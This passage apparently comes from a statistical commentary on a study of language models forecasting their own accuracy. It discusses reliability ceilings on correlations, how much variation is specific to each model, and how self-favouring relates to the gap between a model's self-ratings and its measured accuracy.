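On Capability, r averaged 0.83. With a ceiling of 0.85, for example, the share of reliable variation specific to each model would be 1 − (0.83/0.85)², or about 5%, close to the 4% that the researchers report. Nearly all the reliable variation was common to the models because the same subjects were hard for them. A forecast based on knowledge of AI systems in general could therefore do almost as well as one based on perfect self-knowledge, so the similar correlations for the two kinds of forecast are only weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge. In a test of whether an airline's customer service agent broke company policy, the share specific to each model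 was about 97%.

The 4% may be too low. The simulation treats each score as if the model had answered 20 random questions, but every model answered the same 20. If the questions for one subject happened to be unusually hard, all the models would score badly on it. The simulation counts that as luck, which lowers the ceiling, but the shared difficulty also makes the models agree more, which raises r. With no correction for luck, the share would be 1 − 0.83², or 31%, so the true figure is probably between 4% and 31%. It would also change with a different group of models.

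The 4% figure covers only the pattern of scores across subjects. A model that scores 20 points below the others in every subject has a correlation of 1 with them, so none of its pattern is specific to it. Information about the 20-point gap would still be valuable, because an inflated self-rating gets the model's overall level wrong. So the 4% doesn't mean that models are about equally able, or that information about a model's own level would add almost nothing to its self-rating.

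A model's forecasts about other systems can also reflect its own ability. In an additional experiment on the development subjects, six models saw the exact questions and forecast scores for one another by name. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.28 with the forecasting model's own accuracy, but only 0.21 with the accuracy of the model being forecast. Reading a question seems to start the model working on it, and how well that goes affects its forecast for any system. Forecasts about AI in general may therefore contain some self-knowledge too. On the held-out subjects, though, models' forecasts about themselves fitted their own accuracy only slightly better than other models' accuracy, so the effect may be small.

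### Favouring oneself and still rating too low

The Capability results include each model's measured accuracy, so they can show how self-favouring relates to the gap between rating and success. If R is a model's forecast for itself, G its forecast for AI agents in general and A its accuracy, then

R − A = (R − G) + (G − A).

The left side is the gap. The first bracket is the effect of naming the model, and the second is the gap that remains when the question doesn't name it.

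| What the model saw | Effect of naming the model (R − G) | Gap without naming it (G − A) | Gap (R − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the subject | +7 | −15 | −8 |
| The exact questions | +2 | +5 | +7 |

When given only a description, models favoured themselves by 7 points but still rated themselves 8 points too low. Without the self-favouring, their forecasts would have been worse, at 15 points too low. When given the exact questions, they rated themselves 7 points too high, but only 2 of those points came from naming the model, so they would still have been 5 points too high without self-favouring.

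Some of the models' self-favouring may have been justified, as with people who claim to be better than average, because a model can have a higher success rate than AI agents in general. The models in a study can't all be better than their own average, but they could all be better than "capable AI agents in general" if that group includes many weaker systems that the researchers didn't test. The researchers could remove the ambiguity by asking each model about the average of the tested models, whose accuracy they know, but the comparison would then depend on measured scores, which this kind of design is meant to avoid.
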